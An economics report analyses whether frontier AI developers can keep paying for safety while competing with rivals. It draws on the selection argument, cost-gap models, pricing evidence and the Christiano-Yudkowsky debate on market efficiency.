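# Market Efficiency and Safety Costs in the Frontier AI Industry

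## The argument and its terms

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. Each spends something on reducing the risk that its models cause harm, for instance by testing them before release or training them to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. These precautions take money, staff and time that the company could put into better products, and its rivals may skip them. Whether a company can keep spending on safety while competing with companies that spend less is a question for economics as much as for AI policy.

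A common view is that competition rules out expensive safety measures, because a rival that pays no "alignment tax" (the extra cost of making a model safe) undercuts any lab that pays a large one. Gooen (2026) describes this view in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* in order to dispute it. *Adam Smith meets AI doomers*, an earlier essay on economics and AI risk, makes the same point about pace, since rivals may overtake any firm that slows down.

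At least one developer has reasoned this way about itself. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its policy on managing catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's main justification was that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible companies might take the lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A developer that believes the argument may cut its safety spending whether or not the argument is sound, so the argument is worth checking.

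### Four premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Safety is costly.
2. The cost falls on one developer and not on its rivals.
3. Because of the cost, customers, capital or technical leadership move to the rivals.
4. They move soon enough to matter.

Therefore a developer that pays for safety its rivals skip will lose its place at the frontier in the near term. (Losing here means dropping out of the leading group. A company can do that and still make money.)

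The conclusion depends on all four premises. If safety added little to a developer's costs, for example, it would be hard to see how it could decide who leads. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* attributes something close to this view of costs to the blogger Scott Alexander, paraphrasing him as saying that safety regulation adds at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. That figure covers only training costs, so it leaves out any delay and any loss of usefulness to customers.

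If safety is expensive and every developer pays the same amount for it, prices might rise and the industry might slow down, but no developer would gain an advantage over another.

Or suppose only one developer pays for safety and it loses no customers. This could happen because customers value the added safety, or because deploying late has advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy an AI system. It finds a race to the bottom when the first mover gains an advantage, but it also finds that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments for free, in which case they don't lose by waiting.

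The argument depends on its timing premise, which is easy to overlook. If a cautious developer loses its customers gradually over fifteen years, it may still be among the leaders when the industry decides how to handle much more capable systems.

Each premise is also a matter of degree, which a numbered list hides. Considering only money, suppose a precaution costs a developer *c* dollars a year that its rivals don't spend, and brings in *b* dollars a year from customers who value it. The developer also has slack of *S* dollars, meaning profit or cash it can spend on things other than winning and still stay in the market. Over *T* years the precaution exhausts the slack only if (*c* − *b*) × *T* is greater than *S*. With invented numbers, a precaution that costs $2 billion a year and brings in $0.5 billion a year uses up $4.5 billion in three years. That would force out a start-up with less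 slack than that, but would have little effect on a firm with $100 billion in the bank. So "safety is costly" is too weak a premise on its own. The cost, minus what customers pay for the precaution, has to be large relative to the slack.

Slack is harder to measure in a real company than in an invented example. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $131 billion on hand but also roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. Much of that cash may therefore not be free to spend.

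The sum above also leaves out technical leadership, which a developer can lose while it still has plenty of money. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (p(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) makes a related argument based on leadership alone. It argues that labs with better models improve faster, and that cautious labs develop more slowly than reckless ones. The leading lab therefore tends to be a reckless one, unless policy pushes every lab towards the same standards. This can happen even if every cautious lab stays in business.

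### Three ideas called market efficiency

People who say that "the market is efficient" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Informational efficiency is the claim that the prices of assets such as shares and bonds already reflect the available information, so an investor can't reliably profit from news that everyone has. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this idea to AI, arguing that low real interest rates (rates after inflation) showed markets "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years, and that forecasters should adjust their views accordingly. Anyone who disagreed could bet on rising rates, and they estimated that investors could easily make $1 trillion in US Treasury bonds alone if markets were wrong. Whether or not they were right, their argument has no bearing on whether a cautious developer loses. Investors could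 price Anthropic's shares perfectly, taking its safety spending into account, while Anthropic continued that spending for decades.

According to the selection argument, competition drives out firms with higher costs, so the survivors behave as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers intend. Economists have argued over this since the middle of the twentieth century. Applied to AI, it implies that a founder's sincere concern about safety makes no difference in the end, because the market removes founders who raise their firms' costs by acting on it.

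Another claim is that no profitable opportunity stays unused for long, because somebody notices it and takes it. Unlike selection, this doesn't require any firm to fail, since existing companies can copy whatever is profitable. Applied to safety, the claim implies that if a developer can profit by skipping a precaution, some developer will. It also implies that developers would already have adopted any precaution that paid for itself, so any precaution still missing must be a net cost.

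That last inference seems the weakest, in me-too markets and new ones alike, as one of Gooen's examples shows. Gooen expects that if a company today offered much more robust AI agents at 100 times the usual price, customers would use them for some of their most important work. Either Gooen is wrong about the demand, or nobody can build such agents yet, or developers have missed a chance to profit. The last is quite possible in an industry that replaces its products every few months.

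The case against paying for safety rests on the selection argument and the claim about unused opportunities. The rest of this report is about those two, not informational efficiency.

### What counts as a safety cost

A safety cost is whatever a developer gives up to lower the risk of harm from its models. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the developer as trading safety against usefulness. The safety budget is the limit on how much usefulness the developer is willing or able to sacrifice. Safety costs take several forms, and Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 includes examples of most of them.

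Some safety costs are financial. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the models harder to steal, and separate hardware presumably costs more than shared hardware. Safety also takes staff. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

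Developers pay for compute, the processing power that models run on, whenever they run extra checks on what a model does. Gooen calculates that if a check multiplies the cost of an action by 100, applying it to one action in a thousand raises the total bill by about 10%, and applying it to one in a hundred roughly doubles the bill. Whether developers can afford this kind of safety therefore depends heavily on how well they can pick out the dangerous actions.

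Customers notice how useful a model is. A filter that blocks hackers may also block an engineer checking her own company's software for security flaws, and she may switch to another model. Anthropic's prospectus listed among the risks to investors that safety measures might reduce revenue and "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes the passage.

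The remaining kind of safety cost is lost time. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act in line with human intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial", because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot measure the delay because they never saw the original start date. The objection is fair, and it applies to most safety costs, because usually only the developer knows how large they are.

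Time can serve as a common measure for the other kinds of safety cost. Redwood Research suggests expressing the cost of a safety measure as a slowdown of the whole company, and gives 20% as an illustration. A developer working at 80% of its full speed makes 9.6 months of progress in a year, so it ends the year 2.4 months behind where it would have been, which is a lot when rivals are only a few months away.

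### Who pays, and who benefits

A developer bears a unilateral cost alone, while it and all its rivals bear a common cost equally, for example under a law. The same precaution can be either. Anthropic's six-week delay is unilateral because it binds nobody else. Amodei also wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, which would be a common cost.

This difference explains some otherwise odd behaviour, such as companies asking for limits on themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow the race on their own. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling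 Policy* (2026) now has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Economists who modelled the same logic found that firms may sometimes support regulation because shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, as reported in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

Few costs are perfectly common, though. A US law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a fear among US labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. The label fits only if all the players would prefer a general slowdown, and a developer that sees little danger may not. A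 rule that applies equally to every lab can also burden some more than others. Tech Trenches points out that a lab trying to reach the frontier would pay the same overhead as Anthropic with a fraction of the money.

Private safety protects the paying customer, so it makes for a better product, such as an AI agent that doesn't delete the customer's database. External safety protects third parties who pay the developer nothing, as when a model refuses to help someone design a pathogen. Competition may well supply private safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead to considerable safety investment for many types of accident, but that developers will neglect research into rare catastrophes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also attribute the market failure to harms that fall on third parties,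 and add that a developer that delays a release for testing risks losing market share. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition among the firms that build on a model can raise their safety investment while the model's provider may still invest too little.

The argument about losing is therefore strongest for external safety that one developer pays for alone. But much safety work also benefits the developer. Guarding a model against theft, for example, protects both the public and the developer's most valuable asset.

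### The developers and the time frame

In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, lead the industry. Meta and xAI are trying to catch up. Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind the American companies. They include Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

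"Near-term" means the next few years, while a handful of firms hold this lead. The limit matters because the way safety costs hurt a lab may change. At present, according to *Unit economics vs the singularity*, a lab that stops training better models sees its competitors catch up, undercut it and take its market share. If progress slows, the same essay expects that labs could end up competing on price, because customers can switch easily and rivals can train cheap models on the outputs of expensive ones. Delays hurt a lab most when it must keep training better models to hold its market share, and higher running costs hurt it most when labs compete on price.

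Some expect the pressure to get worse before then. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports a forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, and argues that labs can profit from it only by outpacing competitors and keeping customers from moving to open-weight models. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI says it is concerned about the late stage of development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Amodei, however, claims that Anthropic has repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz quotes this claim in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and only partly accepts it. If Amodei is right, Anthropic has so far taken on at least some costs unilaterally and remained one of the leaders.

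This report starts with the timing premise, since economists have studied how quickly competition removes inefficient firms in many industries besides AI. It then examines how competitive the frontier market is and how large safety costs are. Next, it considers the premise that rivals gain, separately for customers, the race for technical leadership, and pressure from investors and employees. Finally, it tests the whole argument, including the premise that rivals skip what one developer pays for, against other industries and the choices developers have made when safety was expensive.

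## How competition removes inefficiency, and how fast

The original economic work on the selection argument is mostly about which firms survive in the end, and much less about how long the others take to disappear. The speed matters more to a developer deciding what it can afford over the next few years.

### Where the selection argument comes from

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists could predict quite a lot even if firms chose at random, because firms that make losses run out of money and disappear, whatever their reasons for acting. He dropped the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit because a manager who can't foresee the result of a decision can't reliably pick the most profitable one. In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked blindly, and only one road has petrol stations. Anyone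 who knows which road it is can predict where cars will still be moving later.

Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. If wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he hasn't changed his workforce, the average firm still ends up using less labour, because firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have lower costs and are more likely to survive. The pessimistic view of frontier AI applies this argument to safety spending. Developers that spend less on safety are more likely to survive, so average safety spending falls however sincere founders are.

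But Alchian's test for survival is fairly easy to pass. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success," he wrote. A firm has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone jogs. A developer that spends 5% of its revenue on safety can therefore come out ahead of one that wastes 10% on failed products.

Later economists made the claim stronger. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that, in the long run, active competition leaves only firms that have come close to the best possible position, through skill or luck. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that natural selection gives economists good reason to treat firms as if they maximised profit (both quoted in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey, *Market Competition and Selection*). *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, calls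 Alchian's version much milder than Friedman's, since Alchian expected the winners to be only relatively good firms. It also quotes Friedman's exception, that a failing business "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from outside". Outside investors have paid for much of the AI industry's growth, so the exception applies to much of it.

The version of this argument closest to safety is about racial discrimination, because there the extra cost comes from something the owner wants for its own sake. Gary Becker made the argument in a 1957 book. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains that if discrimination pushes down the wages of black workers, an employer who refuses to hire them has to pay more for equally qualified white workers. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999), employers in a perfectly competitive market who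 don't discriminate have lower costs and can eventually drive out those who do, while employers who face little competition can go on discriminating indefinitely.

Becker restates the argument in an encyclopedia entry, *Discrimination, Economic*, where he measures the strength of a prejudice by how much money someone will give up to indulge it. A founder's concern for safety is a much better motive, but it can be measured the same way.

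Becker's entry also describes what happens when laws such as equal-pay rules stop minority wages from falling. Discriminating employers no longer pay extra for their prejudice, so they discriminate more. Safety rules also remove a competitive disadvantage, but for a better purpose, when they make all firms bear a cost that one firm would otherwise bear alone.

The capacity of the low-cost firms also matters. Becker notes that if a minority is a small part of the workforce and some employers have little prejudice, those employers can hire everyone in the group, and other employers' prejudice may barely affect the group's wages. By the same logic, a few careless AI developers could set the terms for the whole industry if they had the chips and staff to serve every customer who wanted to switch. If they were already at full capacity, many customers would have to stay with their current developers.

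Becker wrote that discrimination still existed, and at times flourished, in competitive economies, and that the relative position of black workers in the United States had changed surprisingly little in a hundred years. This is an imperfect test of the selection argument, because Becker thought that perhaps more than half of the earnings gap came from disadvantages such as worse schooling, which competition among employers doesn't remove directly, and he blamed governments for some of the worst discrimination. Still, a century is much longer than the few years that the argument about AI safety allows.

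### What selection needs in order to work

In his 1964 essay *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Sidney Winter asked when selection would produce profit-maximising firms. Blume and Easley describe the model he developed, first alone and later with Richard Nelson. Firms fund their growth from past profits, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. This result depends on prices staying fixed and on all firms having access to the same technology. Neither condition describes frontier AI well, because developers keep many of their methods secret and prices change with every generation of models.

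Selection also needs something like heredity, so that successful traits persist and spread. Winter objected that if a firm makes the right choices by accident, other firms can't learn from it. Safety spending has a related problem, which is that it may not last. A developer can spend heavily on safety this year and cut back next year, in which case it will have lost customers over a policy it no longer follows.

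Luck also makes it harder to infer a company's efficiency from its survival. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and each pair tosses a coin until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A company may therefore have lasted a century by chance. With only three companies leading the AI industry, it's hard to infer much about the cost of safety from which of them is ahead.

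Selection can work without firms failing, because firms can copy the ones that do well. Alchian thought firms copy because they can't work out the best action. They also can't be sure which features made a company successful, so they copy whatever successful companies have in common. AI developers could copy a leader's carelessness or caution this way.

Trial and error doesn't reliably lead a firm to the most efficient way of operating. Alchian compared such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can reach the top of one rock without ever reaching the top of the mound. When market conditions are shifting, the firm can't even tell whether a change helped. An AI developer that adds a strict filter in the same month that a rival releases a better model will struggle to tell which one made it lose customers.

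Firms that maximise profit aren't always the ones that survive. According to Blume and Easley, Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximises expected profit for its owners caps its cash reserves and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A different policy would give it the best chance of surviving. In the terms used earlier for AI developers, keeping slack reduces the owners' expected profit but helps the firm survive.

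Blume and Easley also find that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because firms' choices change the prices that determine which firms are efficient. For example, developer A might have the lowest costs when chips are cheap, and developer B when chips are expensive. As A grows, it buys more chips and pushes up the price, until B has the advantage. The industry may never stabilize, and an efficient firm can fail along the way.

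The discussion so far concerns markets with many firms, but frontier AI has few. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can gain by acting spitefully, which means doing something that lowers its own profit and chances of survival but lowers its rivals' more. A large developer that supports expensive testing rules might be in this position, whatever its motives, if smaller developers find the rules harder to afford. The safety cost would then help the large developer outlast the smaller ones.

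### Slack inside firms

In a 1966 article, Harvey Leibenstein argued that economists had paid too much attention to whether markets direct resources to the right industries, and too little to how badly firms use the resources they already have. He called this poor use of resources X-inefficiency. One of his examples was two similar oil refineries in Egypt, less than a mile apart. For years, one produced twice as much per worker as the other. The less productive refinery then improved dramatically under new management, with the same workers.

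Leibenstein's explanation was that people work less hard, and search less for better methods, when nothing forces them to. A developer with a lot of waste can pay for a new safety precaution by removing some of it, without raising its total costs. But a company under enough pressure to remove waste will also look hard at its safety budget. Whether it cuts waste or safety first depends on what its managers care about, and perhaps on which is easier to see in the accounts.

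Whether a firm removes an inefficiency also depends on who would get the savings. Essential Scholars (2023), in a book on economists at UCLA, recounts how Alchian and Reuben Kessel explained Becker's observation that monopolies discriminated more often than other firms. The observation was puzzling because a monopolist also loses money by turning down a cheaper worker. Alchian and Kessel argued that regulators capped the profits of many monopolies, so the owners couldn't have kept the savings and lost little by spending the money on something else.

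### How long a cost gap takes to matter

A simple model gives a sense of how fast competition acts. Suppose two developers sell similar AI models, and one has higher costs because it pays for safety. Let *d* be the cost gap as a fraction of the price, so *d* = 0.05 means the cautious developer spends an extra 5 cents per dollar of sales. Let *b* here be the difference between their annual growth rates divided by *d*. With *b* = 2, a 5% cost gap makes the cheaper developer grow 10 percentage points a year faster than the cautious one. With *b* = 10, it grows 50 points faster.

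Write *R* for the cautious developer's market share divided by its rival's. If growth responds to the cost gap in this proportional way, then

d*R*/d*t* = −*b* × *d* × *R*, and so *R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × e^(−*b* × *d* × *t*)

where *t* is time in years. *R* therefore halves every ln 2 / (*b* × *d*) years, and ln 2 is about 0.69. For a 5% cost gap this comes to about 7 years at *b* = 2 and 1.4 years at *b* = 10. Other cost gaps give these halving times:

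| Cost gap (*d*) | *b* = 2 | *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 years | 7 years |
| 5% | 7 years | 1.4 years |
| 20% | 1.7 years | 4 months |

Halving the ratio of the cautious developer's market share to its rival's cuts the cautious developer's share by less than half. If each starts with half the market, the cautious developer will have a third after one halving and a fifth after two. With a 5% cost gap, it would fall to a fifth in about 14 years at *b* = 2, but in under three years at *b* = 10. Depending on *b*, the same cost could therefore be harmless or fatal within the period that matters.

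In Winter's model, *b* depends on how much capital firms need, because they grow by reinvesting their profits. If a firm needs *k* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly sales and reinvests everything it earns, it grows at its profit margin divided by *k*, which means *b* is 1/*k*. So *b* is 2 for a firm that needs 50 cents of capital per dollar of sales, and 0.5 for one that needs $2, perhaps because it builds its own data centres. With *b* = 0.5, a 5% cost gap would take about 28 years to halve the ratio. But a developer that can raise money from investors can grow faster than its own profits allow. And if customers can switch easily, *b* may be very high however much capital developers need.

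A firm that is losing share can also keep growing, as long as the market grows fast enough. If the market grows by 50% a year, a cautious developer with a 5% cost gap still grows by at least 36% a year at *b* = 2. At *b* = 10 it could shrink by up to 9% a year, although if the market doubled every year it would still grow by at least 21%. This makes a difference because a growing company can usually hire, buy chips and train new models, while a shrinking one has to choose between them. (It's less comforting if the price of staying at the frontier grows as fast as the market does.)

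The model is crude. It holds the cost gap constant, but rivals may start paying for the same precaution, or the cautious developer may find a cheaper way to take it. It also treats the whole cost as a competitive disadvantage, so *d* should be net of whatever customers will pay for the extra safety. The model doesn't account for lost time. Releasing an AI model six weeks late doesn't raise a developer's cost per sale, and the effect on its market share depends on what rivals release in those six weeks.

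### How long inefficient firms last in practice

Costs differ widely between firms in the same industry, which would not happen if selection worked quickly everywhere. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey of research on productivity reports that within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. Studies of China and India found ratios above five. Studies that follow the same producers over time typically find that 60% to 80% of a producer's productivity lead or lag remains a year later. At that rate, a gap takes between 1.4 and 3 years to halve, and new gaps open as old ones close.

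Some of this is measurement error, and some reflects prices rather than efficiency. But a 5% safety cost is small next to these differences. If *b* were as high as 10 in these industries, plants that are so much less productive would lose nearly all their business within a year or two, and researchers would rarely find them in the data.

Comparing AI labs to factories may make a cautious developer's prospects look better than they are, as Syverson's study of ready-mixed concrete suggests. Concrete is heavy and sets quickly, so buyers can only use nearby plants. Where plants are close together and buyers can easily switch, he found smaller productivity gaps and higher average productivity. Distance doesn't limit which AI model a customer can use, so in this respect frontier AI probably resembles the densest concrete markets.

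In a 2007 study, Nick Bloom and John Van Reenen measured the quality of management at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers telephoned managers and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how it sets targets and rewards good work. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know the firms' financial results. Firms with better scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Very bad management was more common where competition was weak, as Leibenstein would have expected, and in family firms that had handed control to the eldest son. The study can't show how much of the link with competition comes from badly managed firms closing and how much from competition pushing them to improve.

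Becker's prediction has also been tested directly. In *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, Pager (2016) matched employers from an experiment on racial discrimination in hiring to a database recording which of them stayed open. According to The American Conservative's *Do Businesses Pay a Price for Racial Discrimination?*, nearly a quarter of the employers had discriminated against black applicants, and just over a third of those were out of business six years later, more than double the rate among the others. The difference remained after Pager controlled for size, sales, assets and industry.

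This fits the selection argument, but it's weak evidence that discrimination caused the closures. Pager points out that employers who discriminate may also make bad decisions about other things. Even if discrimination caused the whole difference, it raised the chance of closing by only three or four percentage points a year, and nearly two thirds of the discriminating employers were still in business after six years. If safety costs drove developers out of business at about that rate, most cautious developers would survive the next few years, though staying at the frontier is harder than surviving.

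### Christiano and Yudkowsky on an efficient world

In AI debates, the idea that competition leaves few gains unused is best known from a 2021 exchange between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on AI risk. They debated "takeoff speeds", meaning how abruptly AI would transform the world once it became powerful. Although they were not debating safety costs, each relied on a view of how efficient the world is, and those views have consequences for safety.

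Christiano expected gradual change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He expected this partly because AI companies care a great deal about how useful their systems are, so they would already have made any trivial change that made a product ten times better.

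In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano argued that if someone could raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone six months earlier to raise half as much and train one that merely transformed it. He estimated that the world was then spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected that to reach something like trillions before the most dramatic changes. With so much money going into every promising idea, nobody could get far ahead by noticing something everyone else had missed.

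Yudkowsky thought this did not describe the real economy. He argued that the economy "rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness", mostly because of regulation. In his example, someone who invented a 10% better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would still have had an illegal product, and it took something as different as Bitcoin to get round the regulators. In an efficient world, he argued, companies would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19 arrived, because somebody would have worked out how profitable they would be in a pandemic. He also pointed to the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane came from a tiny part of all transport research. He wrote that important inventions often come from areas where so few people are investing that nobody else is close behind.

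Christiano's position was less absolute than the summary suggests. In a November follow-up, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed an AI system that learned Atari games with far less practice than its predecessors. Christiano wasn't very surprised by the jump, since few people had been working on that problem. He claimed that when a field is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be trying to win it. He agreed that his forecast depended on the path to transformative AI running through a crowded field like this. He also said that language modelling in 2021 was not yet very competitive, since it was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry.

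One of Christiano's own predictions shows how long a profitable opportunity can last. He thought that Nvidia was selling its chips at ten times their cost and that the markup would shrink as others caught up. But he admitted that Google had competed with Nvidia for AI customers less aggressively than he had expected. Google had good chips of its own and plenty of money, and a tenfold markup would have given it a very strong incentive to compete. Nvidia's profits have grown enormously since then.

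If Christiano is right about crowded fields, a developer that pays for safety has several close rivals at any time, all with money to spend and looking for small advantages. It would lose customers to them quickly, so *b* in the formula would be high. The argument against paying for safety assumes roughly these conditions, and so does its claim that no profitable precaution stays unused for long.

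If progress is smooth and no developer has a technical secret, a developer that falls two months behind has a model only slightly worse than the best one. It can probably keep many of its customers, and it hasn't missed a sudden breakthrough that would have decided the competition.

Yudkowsky's view implies a less efficient industry. Useful precautions may go unused for years because nobody has looked for them, and a rival may fail to exploit a developer's extra costs. But a small team could unexpectedly make a decisive advance, and then who made it would matter far more than the size of a safety budget. Yudkowsky also didn't think one developer's caution would help much. He wrote that if the developers of a dangerous system held back because they couldn't make it safe, somebody else would go ahead. This can happen even in a very inefficient market, because it takes only one reckless rival.

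Market inefficiency weakens the argument that a developer will lose customers over a modest safety cost, but it has much less effect on the argument that the developer will lose a race.

A commenter on the published debate treats market efficiency as a constraint that can be taut or slack. The constraint is taut if it limits what people can do, and slack if they could move some distance before reaching it. In the commenter's reading, Christiano was thinking of cases such as financial markets, where the constraint is taut, while Yudkowsky had written a book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, about how slack it can be elsewhere.

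Competition can also be stronger in one part of a business than in another. A developer might lose customers over a 2% price difference on a cheap model for routine tasks, but could bear a much larger added cost on its best model, which few rivals can match. A precaution would then be harder to sustain on the cheap model than on the best one, where it would probably do more good.

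## How competitive the frontier market is

Three companies lead the frontier AI industry, and even two can be enough for serious competition. Suppose two companies sell identical models, and each spends $1 to process a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and the unit developers usually bill by). If both charge $3, either one can win every customer by charging $2.90. The other then charges $2.80, and so on until the price is close to $1. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If one of the two also spends 5 cents per million tokens on safety, it can't match a price below $1.05 without losing money, so it loses all its customers.

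Real sellers can often avoid this. If customers think one model is worth 50 cents more than the other, its developer can charge up to 50 cents more and keep them, so it can afford a 5-cent safety cost. Limited capacity also protects sellers. If each company has only enough chips to serve 60% of the market, a company that doesn't match its rival's price cut still sells to the 40% of customers the rival can't serve.

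Economists measure these conditions separately. Concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. A mark-up is the gap between the price and the cost of supplying one more unit. If that unit costs $1 to supply and sells for $3, the mark-up is 67% of the price. The operating margin also subtracts fixed costs such as research and training, so a developer can have a high mark-up and still lose money.

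A switching cost is whatever a customer gives up by changing supplier. Researchers can't observe it directly, but they can count how many customers switch each year or see how large a price difference customers accept without switching. A market is contestable if rivals or newcomers can displace the leaders, and the simplest measure of this is how long leaders keep their position.

Customers respond quickly to a cost gap (*b* is high in the previous section's formula) when products are similar and switching is easy. Slack depends on mark-ups and on how much of them goes to cover fixed costs.

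### Evidence of strong rivalry

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, compares models by price and by their scores on common tests. It calls the models with the best score at each price the AI economic frontier. Over three years the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight, and models stayed on it for only a few months. The number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

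Over the same period, the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%, roughly halving every year. This doesn't prove that competition is strong, since the cost of running models also fell. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices since 2020, competition replaced better technology as the main cause of price cuts around May 2024. But the statistical test behind this claim can detect only a change in the trend, not its cause. Despite lower prices, customers' bills may not have fallen, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

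*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines customers using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can buy access to hundreds of models from many suppliers. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February.

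Much of this movement was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of the leading OpenAI and Google models hardly changed. On Azure, about half of firms used a single model in a given month. Most of those that used several still concentrated more than 90% of their usage in one, so they were probably only trying out the others.

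Better models cost more and also attract more customers, which can make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this problem, Demirer and colleagues compared suppliers of the same model. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so several companies may sell access to an identical DeepSeek model at different prices. The study's preferred estimate, which adjusted for each supplier's usual popularity and each model's popularity on each day, was a price elasticity of −1.11, meaning that a supplier that raises its price by 1% sells about 1.1% fewer tokens. Without adjusting for differences between models, the estimate was only −0.55.

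An elasticity of −1.11 would be good news for a cautious developer. A 5% price rise would reduce its volume once, by around 5.5%, whereas at *b* = 10 a 5% cost gap reduces its growth by 50 percentage points every year. But I wouldn't apply the estimate to frontier developers. It covers only open models, because closed models cost almost the same wherever customers buy them. It also captures only the immediate response, and the long-run response is probably much larger. If a seller's customers were permanently this insensitive to price, it would make the most profit by charging about ten times its cost, and it's hard to believe that companies hosting the same free model could do that.

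*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found an even weaker link between price and usage. Models priced 10% lower had 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. This estimate compares different models, so it mixes the effects of price and quality, a problem Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid.

Developers of closed models rarely change a model's price after release. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of the weeks they observed, compared with 10.5% for open models. New Claude models launched at about the same price as the ones they replaced. Much of the fall in quality-adjusted prices therefore came from developers releasing better models at similar prices.

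There are exceptions. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, the more capable model that followed it in August 2025. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has also cut the prices of its latest models to win customers in the business market, which Anthropic leads.

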